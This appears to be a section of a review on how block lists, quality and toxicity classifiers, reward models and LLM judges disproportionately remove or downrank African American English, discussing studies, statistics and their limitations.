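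## Block lists, quality classifiers and toxicity classifiers: how much African American English they remove

Developers also filter text with block lists, quality classifiers and toxicity classifiers, mostly to clean web pages for training language models. Researchers have measured how these filters affect AAE more directly than they have for CoLA classifiers, and in most tests the filters treated AAE worse than standard English. Whether an acceptability filter would do the same depends on what triggers the removals, which may be vocabulary, such as swear words and slang, or grammar, such as negative concord. The criticism of CoLA classifiers is about grammar, so removals triggered by swear words do little to support it.

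### The C4 block list

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, consists of web pages from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Its makers dropped pages with fewer than five sentences and pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English. They also dropped every page that contained any word from a block list. The list was made to stop a search engine from suggesting offensive words as people typed, and it includes the word "sex" as well as slurs and obscenities.

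Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the block list. The list had removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. The removal rates differed greatly by dialect:

| Most likely dialect of the page | Share the block list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
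| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

These are removal rates, not false rejection rates, because the makers of C4 surely wanted to exclude some of the pages. Many others were removed by mistake. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. The sample covered all dialects together, so we can't tell from it how many of the AAE removals were mistakes. One likely source of mistakes is a racial slur on the list that many Black speakers have reclaimed.

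A block list checks only for listed words, so "He don't have no camera", which contains none, would pass. But the list still reduced AAE grammar in C4. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran a program that detects 17 grammatical features of AAE on likely AAE pages from C4 before and after block-list filtering. Every feature was less frequent afterwards, and copula absence, the most common feature before filtering, became far less common. A shortage of AAE grammar in filtered text is therefore weak evidence that a filter penalised grammar, since it may have removed the grammar along with the swear words.

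### How reliable the dialect labels are

The 42% figure also depends on how Dodge and colleagues identified AAE. They used a statistical model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had built from 60 million geolocated tweets and census data on race and ethnicity. The model learned which words were typical of places with many Black, Hispanic or white residents. For each web page, it estimates the probability of four varieties of English, and Dodge and colleagues assigned the page to the most probable one. A page labeled AAE therefore has vocabulary similar to that of tweets from places with many Black residents. The label doesn't show who wrote the page or whether it contains AAE grammar.

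Deas and colleagues checked the same model's labels with three AAE speakers who had studied linguistics or computational linguistics. The speakers found AAE features in 44.7% of the C4 pages to which the model gave an AAE probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those above 0.9. Many of the wrongly labelled pages were lists of search terms and the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The speakers also recognised some Hawaiian Creole. They did not check pages with a probability below 0.5, which made up at least three-quarters of the C4 pages that the model counted as AAE.

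The measurement is also partly circular, because a slur on the block list can make the model more likely to label a page as AAE and also cause the page to be removed. Rap lyrics probably add to this effect. Before block-list filtering, nearly 15% of the pages labelled AAE shared a run of at least eight tokens (words or parts of words) with known hip hop lyrics.

Suppose that 40% of the pages labelled AAE really were AAE, and that the block list removed those at the same rate as White-aligned pages. It would have needed to remove about 66% of the mislabelled pages to reach the 42% removal rate for all pages labelled AAE. That seems high even for song lyrics and keyword lists, so the list probably removed real AAE disproportionately, but the size of the disparity is uncertain.

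### What quality classifiers reward

Block lists get more attention than quality classifiers but remove much less text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on sentences and pages from a 2024 web snapshot that named people. The C4 block list removed roughly 2–4%, depending on the gender and origin of the person named, and three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1%. Two quality filters removed 11–17% and 33–45%. The experiment did not measure dialect, but it suggests that a small bias in a quality filter could remove more AAE than a large bias in a block list. Outsiders often can't check for such a bias because, as Stranisci and Hardmeier found in a survey of 55 technical reports on language models, recent reports tend not to disclose their filtering scripts or results.

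A typical quality classifier learns to distinguish text that its developers consider good, such as Wikipedia and published books, from random web pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the classifier OpenAI used for GPT-3 and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each factor had a modest effect. For example, a doubling of local home values was associated with a one-percentage-point rise in the average score.

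Subject and format mattered more. Among opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food. Doubling the length added 9 points, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5. News articles from unreliable outlets scored as well as those from reliable ones.

The most relevant test for grammar used 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an exam for learners of English. The classifier's quality scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with human examiners' grades, and the essay question predicted the scores far better than the grades did. Examiners grade more than grammar, but a classifier that mainly measured correct English should have followed their grades more closely. GPT-3's filter seems to have favored the topics and style of encyclopedias and news, so everyday AAE would score lower even if its grammar had no effect.

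Style also affects the scores that newer classifiers give. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested three that score web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to keep the information unchanged. Average scores rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. With a threshold of 3, roughly 5–7% of pages went from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier. The study did not test dialects, and the rewriting may also have tidied up messy pages.

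### Sixteen filters compared

Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters on AAE, including language detectors, quality and toxicity classifiers, and language models that rate text. They took 235,490 likely AAE pages and as many likely White-aligned pages from RedPajama-v2, a large collection of lightly filtered web text. The dialect model had given each page a probability of at least 0.8 of belonging to its group.

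The filters use different scales, so the researchers converted each score x to a z-score:

z = (x − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Thirteen of the 16 filters gave AAE pages lower average scores than White-aligned pages. The scores are z-scores, so −0.5 means half a standard deviation below that filter's average. Signs were reversed where necessary so that a higher score always meant a page was more likely to be kept.

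Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains little AAE. Using Wikipedia alone doesn't explain the result, because at least two of the three other filters that used it scored AAE lower. Topic may have contributed, since many pages labelled AAE are about musicians, and Wikipedia has many articles on them.

The share of AAE pages a filter rejects depends on its threshold as well as their average score. Suppose AAE pages score 0.3 standard deviations lower on average than White-aligned pages, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same spread. A lenient threshold that rejects 10% of White-aligned pages would reject about 16% of AAE pages. A strict one that keeps only 10% of White-aligned pages would keep about 6% of AAE pages. The comparison is also limited because the dialect labels are unreliable and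 the White-aligned pages were about 50% longer on average, which would have raised their scores on a filter like GPT-3's.

Strict filtering does go with very little AAE in practice. Deas and colleagues estimated its share of the pages in several public training corpora:

| Corpus | Share of pages labelled AAE |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
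| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

FineWeb-Edu contains the pages from FineWeb that an educational-quality classifier scored highly. The share of AAE is about 30 times lower in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb. Many of the pages labelled AAE are lyrics or keyword lists, so much of the drop may reflect what the filter was designed to do. Deas and colleagues caution that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, because everyday AAE conversation is rare on the web.

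The researchers ran the filters on transcripts of conversations with AAE speakers, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. The transcripts are the most natural AAE and contain its grammar, but they have less of the slang and respelling common in lyrics and tweets. Their higher scores suggest that vocabulary, spelling and subject matter lowered scores more than grammar did. But the researchers had no matching SAE transcripts, so grammar could still have lowered the scores of the AAE transcripts.

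None of the 16 filters was a CoLA classifier. The closest was probably a model that scores a page by how well its word sequences match Wikipedia's. Unfamiliar grammar would lower that score, but so would an unfamiliar name or spelling.

### Detoxified models and perplexity

Toxicity classifiers rate how offensive a text is. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, researchers in 2019 found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. Another 2019 study found that models were up to twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive. Developers nevertheless used such classifiers to "detoxify" language models, or make them less likely to produce offensive text.

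Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested what detoxification did to GPT-2's ability to handle AAE. Their main measure was perplexity. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | earlier words)]

where p(wᵢ | earlier words) is the probability that the model gave to each word after seeing the ones before it. If a model gave every word a probability of 1/50, its perplexity would be 50, as if it were guessing among 50 equally likely words each time. Lower is better.

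The researchers measured perplexity on inoffensive White-aligned tweets and on AAE versions of the same tweets.

| Model | White-aligned | AAE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unchanged | 62 | 193 | 3.1 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 156 | 540 | 3.5 |
| Steering by a toxicity classifier | 133 | 425 | 3.2 |
| Steering by a second language model | 95 | 328 | 3.5 |

Xu and colleagues describe the increase in perplexity for AAE as disproportionately large. That is clearly true in points, but most of the gap existed before detoxification. Further training on non-toxic text multiplied perplexity by 2.5 for White-aligned tweets and by only slightly more, 2.8, for AAE. The evidence of added bias is stronger for the method that uses a second language model, at settings that give that model more influence. As the researchers increased its influence, the ratio rose from 3.1 to 11, then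 26, and finally 384.

These figures don't cover the method most like an acceptability filter, in which GPT-2 wrote ten continuations of a prompt and the system returned the one that a toxicity classifier rated least toxic. This method doesn't change the model, so its perplexity stays the same. Xu and colleagues instead had crowdworkers compare the output of all four methods with that of ordinary GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. The detoxified output did worse on AAE prompts for topic, fluency and style. However, the sample was small, and crowdworkers who did not know AAE might have rated good AAE as less fluent.

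Later the same year, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) found a similar pattern in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They filtered the training data, removing C4 pages with high toxicity scores, and trained new models on the rest. Filtering made the models worse at predicting both kinds of tweet, but the loss was larger for AAE. Much of the gap again existed without the extra filtering, when the model's perplexity was about 252 on AAE tweets and 118 on White-aligned ones.

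Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate the toxicity of what the unfiltered model wrote after prompts in each dialect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.11 after AAE prompts and 0.10 after White-aligned prompts. The difference in automatic scores was much larger, so at least part of it probably came from the classifier.

They also proved that perplexity can fail to reveal bias in a filter on a model's output. Suppose a filter gives every text at least a probability ε of being kept. Filtering can then reduce the probability of a text to no less than ε times its original value. The average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, can therefore rise by at most

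−(ln ε) ÷ n

for a text of n tokens. If a filter kept only 1% of good AAE texts, each 100 tokens long, the loss would rise by at most 0.046. Perplexity would go from 252 to no more than 264, even though the false rejection rate was 99%. The same limit applies to acceptability filters, so a developer who found no change in perplexity after adding one would have learned almost nothing about its effect on AAE.

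### Swear words or grammar

The AAE tweets in these experiments differ from standard English in vocabulary and spelling as well as grammar. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of these differences on hate-speech classifiers. They trained one BERT model on the Davidson dataset of labelled tweets and another on the Founta dataset, then ran both on 50,000 tweets that Blodgett and colleagues' model scored as very likely AAE.

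To test vocabulary, they replaced the swear words in about 6,000 tweets with milder words of similar meaning. To test grammar, they searched all 50,000 tweets for phrases typical of four groups of AAE features. The table gives the share of tweets that received each label.

| Tweets | Offensive (Davidson) | Hate speech (Founta) | Abusive (Founta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With swear words | 96.2% | 27.9% | 67.8% |
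| Same tweets, swear words replaced | 64.1% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| All 50,000 tweets | 28.5% | 5.4% | 19.9% |
| "We was", "finna" and similar | 28.3% | 5.6% | 20.7% |
| "He be", "he been" and similar | 27.9% | 5.3% | 21.5% |
| "Ain't", "he done" and similar | 28.7% | 5.5% | 21.7% |
| "Don't never", "he don't" and similar | 25.4% | 2.2% | 20.3% |

Replacing swear words greatly changed the labels, especially the hate-speech label. Tweets containing the listed grammatical phrases got nearly the same labels as the whole collection. Harris and colleagues concluded that the four groups of features had little effect.

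The evidence on vocabulary is better than the evidence on grammar. The vocabulary test compared two versions of the same tweets, although the replacements were imperfect. In a manual check of 50 tweets, 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. The grammar test had no SAE versions and instead compared some AAE tweets with a collection that was already mostly AAE, so a bias against AAE grammar in general could have affected both groups equally. The phrase lists also included "wanna" and "gonna", which many SAE speakers use, and a few phrases containing slurs. Only 138 tweets matched the last group, which includes negative concord, so its 25.4% figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

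A newer paper, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026), makes the missing comparison and finds that grammar does matter. Törnberg wrote 20 angry or frustrated messages and 15 personal introductions in SAE, then produced AAE versions with the same content. Most of the changes were grammatical, such as habitual "be", copula absence and negative concord, but a few were pronunciation spellings, such as "-in'" for "-ing". He asked 19 language models yes-or-no questions about each text.

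Eighteen of the 19 models labeled the AAE messages toxic more often than the SAE ones, by nine percentage points on average. All 19 were less likely to rate the tone of the AAE introductions as professional, by an average of 77 points. The experiment used few texts, and they may contain more AAE features than most people would write. It also can't show which feature had the most effect. But both versions of a message expressed the same anger, so differences in content or swearing can't explain the gap in toxicity labels.

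The two experiments are compatible. Swear words can account for most of a hate-speech classifier's decisions about tweets, while grammar has a smaller effect that shows up only in comparisons of matched sentences. Törnberg's models were also much larger than BERT and had no special training on hate speech, so they may have learned different associations with AAE.

The most useful finding for acceptability filters may be that grammar had a modest effect on judgments of toxicity, to which it should be irrelevant, and a very large effect on judgments of professional tone, or how standard the writing sounded. CoLA's labels are much closer to the second kind of judgment, since they mark AAE constructions such as "John write books" as errors and train a classifier to judge form. A CoLA classifier could therefore react to AAE grammar more strongly than the toxicity results suggest, while ignoring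 many of the swear words that trigger a block list.

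## Reward models and large language models as judges of dialect

Many newer systems have no separate grammar classifier. They generate several replies to a prompt, score each one with a model that predicts which replies people will like, and show only the reply with the highest score. The scoring model isn't explicitly trained to check grammar, but if it tends to score AAE below SAE, the system will still discard good AAE.

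### The best of several candidates

A reward model takes a prompt x and a reply y and returns a score r(x, y). Developers train it on pairs of replies to the same prompt, usually after a crowdworker has marked the better one, and the model learns to score that reply higher. They mainly use the scores to train a language model to produce high-scoring replies. The scores can also be used while the system is running, as in best-of-n selection, where the system generates n candidates and returns the one with the highest score. A large language model (LLM) can do the same job when asked to grade replies or pick the better of two, which is known as LLM-as-a-judge.

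A threshold filter keeps every candidate that scores well enough, whereas best-of-n selection keeps only one. With ten good candidates, best-of-n discards nine whatever their dialect, so the false rejection rate is a poor measure of dialect bias. It is more useful to measure how often the selected candidate is in AAE.

Suppose half the candidates are in AAE, half are in SAE, and all are equally good. The scores for each dialect follow a bell curve with the same spread, but the AAE scores average half a standard deviation lower.

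| Candidates | Chance that the winner is in AAE |
|---|---|
| 1 AAE, 1 SAE | 36% |
| 5 AAE, 5 SAE | 30% |
| 50 AAE, 50 SAE | 22% |

An unbiased scorer would pick AAE 50% of the time. If the scorer is biased against AAE, the chance falls as the number of candidates grows, because the winner comes from the top of the range, where a small difference in average scores matters most. A developer who generates more candidates to improve quality may therefore remove more AAE. One of the detoxification methods that Xu and colleagues tested selected text this way, returning the least toxic of ten continuations.

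### Reward models on paired texts

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models with up to 20 billion parameters. They started from RewardBench, a collection of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected reply, and removed the programming examples, which left 1,843 examples. They then rewrote the prompts and replies in AAE, using *VALUE*'s grammar rules and PhonATe, a program that respells words to reflect AAE pronunciation.

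Their first experiment measured accuracy, meaning how often a model scored the chosen reply above the rejected one. All 17 models were less accurate in AAE than in SAE, by one to seven percentage points (four on average), and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Both replies were in the same dialect, so a general penalty on AAE can't explain the drop. For example, one model scored a refusal above a reply that supplied a PIN when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored the reply with the PIN higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Best-of-n selection could therefore return worse replies to AAE speakers even if every candidate were in AAE.

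The researchers also compared the scores for the same reply in SAE and AAE. They reported the effect size d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. All 17 models scored the SAE versions higher on average, with d between 0.44 and 1.03. If the differences are normally distributed, the SAE version would score higher in about 67% of pairs when d is 0.44 and about 85% when d is 1.03.

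Results were mixed on text written by people. Mire and colleagues ran the models on 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets, in which people had written both versions. Nine models scored AAE higher, six scored SAE higher, and two showed no clear difference. Both datasets have weaknesses. The tweets had no prompts, so the models were scoring an unfamiliar kind of text. The rewritten replies put AAE grammar and pronunciation spellings into a chatbot's prose, and AAE-speaking students had rated PhonATe's output only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. The unanimous result on those replies is therefore better evidence about rewritten AAE than about AAE as people write it.

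A final experiment tested whether the scores would steer conversations towards SAE. None of the 17 models favoured replies in the user's dialect for both SAE and AAE prompts. The average effect in favour of SAE replies was 0.62 after SAE prompts and 0.57 after AAE prompts, so the user's dialect made little difference. A chatbot that learned from these scores would tend to answer AAE speakers in SAE. This experiment also used the rewritten text, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

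*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested ten reward models built on Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Its AAE was more natural because AAE speakers had rewritten the reasoning problems themselves. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once after the SAE version of a problem and once after the AAE version. The difference was statistically significant for eight models, but the effects were small (at most 0.25) and their direction depended on the subject. On average, the models gave higher scores after the SAE version of algorithm problems and after the AAE version of logic and planning problems.

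These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because Yang changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. In best-of-n selection, every candidate answers the same question, so shifting all their scores equally would not affect which one is selected, but a penalty on AAE answers would put those answers at a disadvantage.

### Perplexity after an AAE context

Developers can also rank candidates without human labels by using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used real tweets to examine how dialect affects perplexity.

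The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash translate 17,495 tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' corpus into SAE and then translate the results back into AAE. After they removed 16 failures, 17,479 sets remained, each containing a tweet and its two translations. Three AAE speakers on the research team checked 2,000 sets. In 91.3% of these, all three agreed on whether the SAE version kept the meaning.

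Each tweet and its SAE translation were then split into a context and a continuation. For example, "I was finna call you later," continues with "but I hadda finish my homework first" in AAE and "but I had to finish my homework first" in SAE. Six instruction-tuned models with public weights scored every combination of context and continuation. All six gave the SAE continuation a lower perplexity than the AAE one, even after an AAE context.

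Some of this difference may be unrelated to dialect. Gemini wrote the SAE continuations, and machine-written text is usually easier for language models to predict than tweets. Spellings such as "hadda" also raise perplexity, regardless of grammar.

To find out which AAE features had the most effect, the researchers calculated a bias score for each pair:

bias = [log P(S | s) − log P(A | s)] + [log P(S | a) − log P(A | a)]

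Here s and a are the SAE and AAE contexts, S and A are the corresponding continuations, and P is the model's probability for a continuation after a given context. The score is zero if the model favours the matching dialect equally in both contexts, and positive if it favours SAE overall. The average was positive for all six models and for all four groups of features. In every model, it was highest for the group that is mainly negative concord.

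Negative concord also caused more errors than uninflected verbs in the inference experiment in *VALUE*, so it has proved difficult for language models under two quite different methods. The evidence from the tweets is weaker, though, because the researchers sorted different tweets by feature rather than adding or removing a feature within the same tweet. The score is also a sum over all the words in a continuation, so differences in length could affect the ranking.

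### The exception in the multiple-choice test

The same six models also took a multiple-choice test. Each saw a context and both continuations, in random order, and had to pick the one that followed best. These are the results from the main audit:

| Model | Picked AAE after an AAE context | Picked SAE after an SAE context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (27 billion parameters) | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion, distilled) | 50.5% | 49.5% |
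| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion) | 43.4% | 71.0% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 40.1% | 79.1% |
| Phi-3 Medium (14 billion) | 30.4% | 79.9% |

Only Gemma-3 usually picked the continuation that matched the dialect of the context. DeepSeek-R1 picked each dialect about half the time whether the context was AAE or SAE, which suggests that its choices were random or did not depend on dialect. The other four models usually picked the SAE continuation, even after an AAE context.

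Gemma-3's result matters for filtering because the same model gave SAE a lower perplexity than AAE after AAE contexts. A developer who asked Gemma-3 which reply was better could keep more AAE than one who ranked replies by its perplexity.

The multiple-choice figures depend heavily on where the researchers cut the sentences. When they cut at a different point, Phi-4 picked AAE after an AAE context 60.1% of the time instead of 40.1%, and all six models picked it more than half the time. The researchers attribute this to errors where the context meets the continuation. The matching continuation comes from the same sentence as the context, so it always fits, but the other one can repeat or drop a word, and the models may avoid it for that reason. This explanation is plausible, and the bias score barely changed with the cutting point. Even so, the multiple-choice test alone can't establish that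 most models pick SAE over AAE.

### What this means for perplexity filters

A perplexity filter keeps a text if its perplexity is below a cutoff. Yang tested nine base models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families and found that the average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, was 0.56 higher for AAE versions of reasoning problems than for the SAE originals. That difference multiplies perplexity by e^0.56, or about 1.75. With a cutoff of 100, an AAE version would typically pass only if its SAE original scored below about 57.

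The true gap may be smaller, because the SAE problems come from popular benchmarks that the models may have seen in training, which would make them unusually easy to predict. The tweet study has a different weakness, since Gemini wrote its SAE text, but both studies found a gap in the same direction, as did Xu and colleagues for GPT-2 in 2021.

Models' greater uncertainty about AAE text probably does not come mainly from how they split words into pieces, although "buildin'" breaks into more pieces than "building". When Yang made instruction-tuned models read the text one character at a time, they were still less certain about what came next in the AAE version in 93% of pairs, the same share as with normal splitting. Respelling words to suit the splitting would therefore probably not make a perplexity filter fair.

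Krishna and colleagues used a CoLA classifier in place of perplexity. A developer who switched back to perplexity to avoid CoLA's labels would probably still discard a disproportionate share of good AAE text.

### What models write in reply to dialect

A selection step can keep AAE only if the generator writes some. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 replied to ten varieties of English. Both models are now old, but the study is useful because it covered many dialects and used messages written by their speakers.

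The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each variety. Two reviewers then counted how often ten distinctive features of that variety appeared in the messages and the replies. The replies to Standard American English had 78% as many instances of these features as the messages, and those to standard British English had 72%. The figure was 16% for Indian English, 13% for Nigerian English and 10% for Kenyan English. For Irish, Scottish, Singaporean, Jamaican and African American English, it was between 2% and 4%. The African American English messages contained 63 instances, and the replies contained 2.

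These percentages are not error rates, because people often answer a message without copying the sender's grammar. Some of the SAE features, such as the "-s" on verbs, would appear in almost any reply in standard English. The differences among the other varieties are harder to explain this way. Varieties with larger potential speaker populations kept more of their features, and Fleisig and colleagues suggest that this is due to the amount of training data. Even for standard British English, the share of texts with distinctively British spelling was 40 percentage points lower in the replies than in the messages.

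Native speakers of each variety also rated replies on five-point scales. On average, they rated replies to the eight non-standard varieties as 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescending than replies to the two standard varieties. They also rated the model's comprehension 9% lower. However, speakers did not rate replies to AAE as more stereotyping than replies to standard English. They rated GPT-3.5's replies as more stereotyping when it was asked to imitate the sender's style, and GPT-4's imitations as more stereotyping still.

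*AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) reports that when a user asked ChatGPT-4 to write an academic abstract in Nigerian English, the result exaggerated the variety's features and borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) used interviews in which AAE speakers talked to Black interviewers they knew well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini each received five turns of a conversation and a summary of the next turn, then wrote that turn 50 times. The instructions did not mention dialect. A classifier searched the generated turns for five grammatical features, including habitual "be", copula absence and negative concord.

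It found at least one feature in 14% of the turns people had spoken, compared with 7.5% of those written by GPT-4.1 mini, 7.1% by Gemini without step-by-step reasoning and 5.0% by Gemini with it. The human figure is based on only 100 turns, so it could plausibly be as low as 8%. These models write some AAE without being told to, so a ranker that favoured SAE would have some to remove. The AAE was concentrated in certain conversations. With GPT-4.1 mini, 61 of the 100 conversations produced no detectable feature in any of 50 attempts, so generating more candidates would often not have produced one in AAE.

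### Steering a model towards the user's dialect

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* also proposes a remedy called activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. Activations are the numbers that a model computes in each of its layers as it reads a text. If a model processes AAE and SAE differently, its activations should differ in a consistent way, and adding that difference back should shift the model towards AAE. The method has four steps:

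1. Run the model on 7,000 AAE contexts and their SAE translations. In each layer, subtract the SAE activations from the AAE ones and average the results. This gives a "dialect direction" for that layer.
2. Find the layers that matter most. For 1,200 sentences, add random noise to the words that carry AAE features, then restore the original activations one layer at a time. Select the four layers whose restoration most increases the model's preference for AAE continuations.
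3. Choose how strongly to steer by trying several settings on 1,000 other pairs.
4. While the model is running, add the dialect direction to the activations in the four selected layers.

In symbols, the last step replaces the activation h in a layer with

h + β × w × v

where v is the dialect direction, w is the layer's share of the total effect found in step 2, and β is the overall strength.

The researchers tested the method on 2,000 pairs they had not used in the earlier steps. The following figures come from that test set, so the right baseline is the unsteered model's results on the same pairs.

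| Model | Picked AAE after an AAE context, unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.3% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-3 | 42.9% | 61.0% |
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 50.1% |

Steering raised the share of dialect-matched choices after AAE contexts by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 6 to 12 points for fine-tuning on dialect-matched text. After SAE contexts, the share of matched choices stayed within three points of the unsteered figure, and scores on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic barely changed.

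Gemma-3 is no longer an exception in these figures. Without steering, it picked AAE 42.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% in the main audit. The researchers warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly because they come from different samples. But with 2,000 pairs, sampling error should be only about two points either way, so the samples must differ by more than chance. The gain from steering is more trustworthy than either starting figure because it was measured on the same model and the same pairs.

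Three AAE speakers also compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE contexts without knowing which was which. They judged the steered text a better match for the writer's dialect in 73.0% of cases and the unsteered text in 9.8%, with ties in the rest. They found the steered text more natural in 63.3% of cases and the unsteered text in 10.6%. They flagged exaggerated or stereotyped AAE in 5.1% of the steered continuations and 35.2% of the unsteered ones. However, the raters belonged to the research team, and three people cannot represent all AAE speakers.

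Steering helps much less with a perplexity filter. On the test set, Phi-4's perplexity for dialect-matched continuations was 123.9 in AAE and 26.7 in SAE. Steering changed these figures to 107.4 and 27.9, so perplexity was still nearly four times as high in AAE. The method also requires access to a model's internals, so customers who use a closed model over the internet can't apply it.

### Language models as judges

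An LLM's bias when it judges text can differ from its bias when it writes. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 AAE tweets and their SAE versions for 12 traits on a scale from 1 to 5. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model.

Articulation is among the traits closest to fluency. When the models rated each tweet alone, all three rated SAE as more articulate, with effect sizes of roughly 0.6 to 0.7. When they saw both versions together, most of the gaps grew, and DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by about 52% on average. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show an increase.

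Developers often ask a judge to pick the better of two replies, so a test on single texts could miss part of the bias. Kondapally and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gap for some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but did not reliably reduce it when the model saw both versions side by side.

The audit of AAE tweets found that a judge's verdict can depend on dialect even on the simpler question of whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Of the six models tested, Gemma-3 gave the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet the same label 85% of the time, and Llama 3.1 did so 47% of the time. Bad translations could cause some of the disagreement, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only tweets that met two conditions: the model gave the same label to the original AAE and to Gemini's translation of the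 SAE version back into AAE, and AAE speakers had judged that back-translation natural. Agreement between the AAE and SAE labels rose only slightly, to 87% for Gemma-3 and 53% for Llama 3.1.

Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, had three small models judge toxicity in 60 language varieties, including rule-based versions of ten English dialects. They reported "dialectal consistency" of 96% to 98% for English. This figure is 100% minus the average difference in accuracy between the standard variety and its dialects. A judge that guessed at random would therefore score close to 100%, and a high score doesn't show that a judge gave the same verdict on the same statement across dialects. The high consistency is also much less impressive because agreement with human ratings across all the varieties was only about 49%.

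Other researchers have asked language models to grade dialect directly. *EnDive* (2025), a benchmark of test questions in several dialects, includes a prompt for a model to act as an expert linguist and score a text from 1 to 7 for grammar, word choice and naturalness in a named dialect. Unlike a CoLA label, this prompt specifies which dialect's grammar to apply, but that helps only if the model knows that grammar.

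Evidence from Thailand suggests that LLM judges may not assess dialect fluency reliably. *Assessing Thai Dialect Performance in LLMs with Automatic Benchmarks and Human Evaluation* (2025) tested Gemini 2 and GPT-4o as judges of fluency in Thai dialects. For Lanna, a northern variety, Gemini's scores correlated at only 0.54 with native speakers' scores, although Gemini wrote the dialects fairly well. The researchers dropped the automatic judges and relied on people.

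Language model judges have done better with some varieties of English. *DiaLLM* (2026) compared methods of training models to write British, Indian and Australian English. The judgments of Microsoft's Phi-4 broadly matched those of human annotators on which method produced more distinctive British and Indian English. Training with a reward for dialect raised the reward, but evaluators did not find the text more convincing than the output of ordinary fine-tuning. Best-of-n selection with such a reward could likewise return text that has more dialect features without sounding more like a speaker of the dialect.

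A judge that is supposed to accept AAE grammar must also recognise it. De Timmerman and colleagues asked their models whether each of five features appeared in 100 conversation excerpts and compared the answers with a linguist's. They scored the models by F1, which combines missed features and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1. With prompts that the models wrote themselves, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.91 with reasoning and 0.69 without it, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.65.

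Most of the errors were false alarms. With the researchers' own prompts, fewer than a quarter of the excerpts in which GPT-4.1 mini or non-reasoning Gemini reported a missing "-s" had one. A judge with this weakness could accept garbled text as dialect. Gemini with reasoning was the best at recognising AAE features but used them least in its own turns, so a model that can recognise the grammar won't necessarily treat it as a normal way to write.

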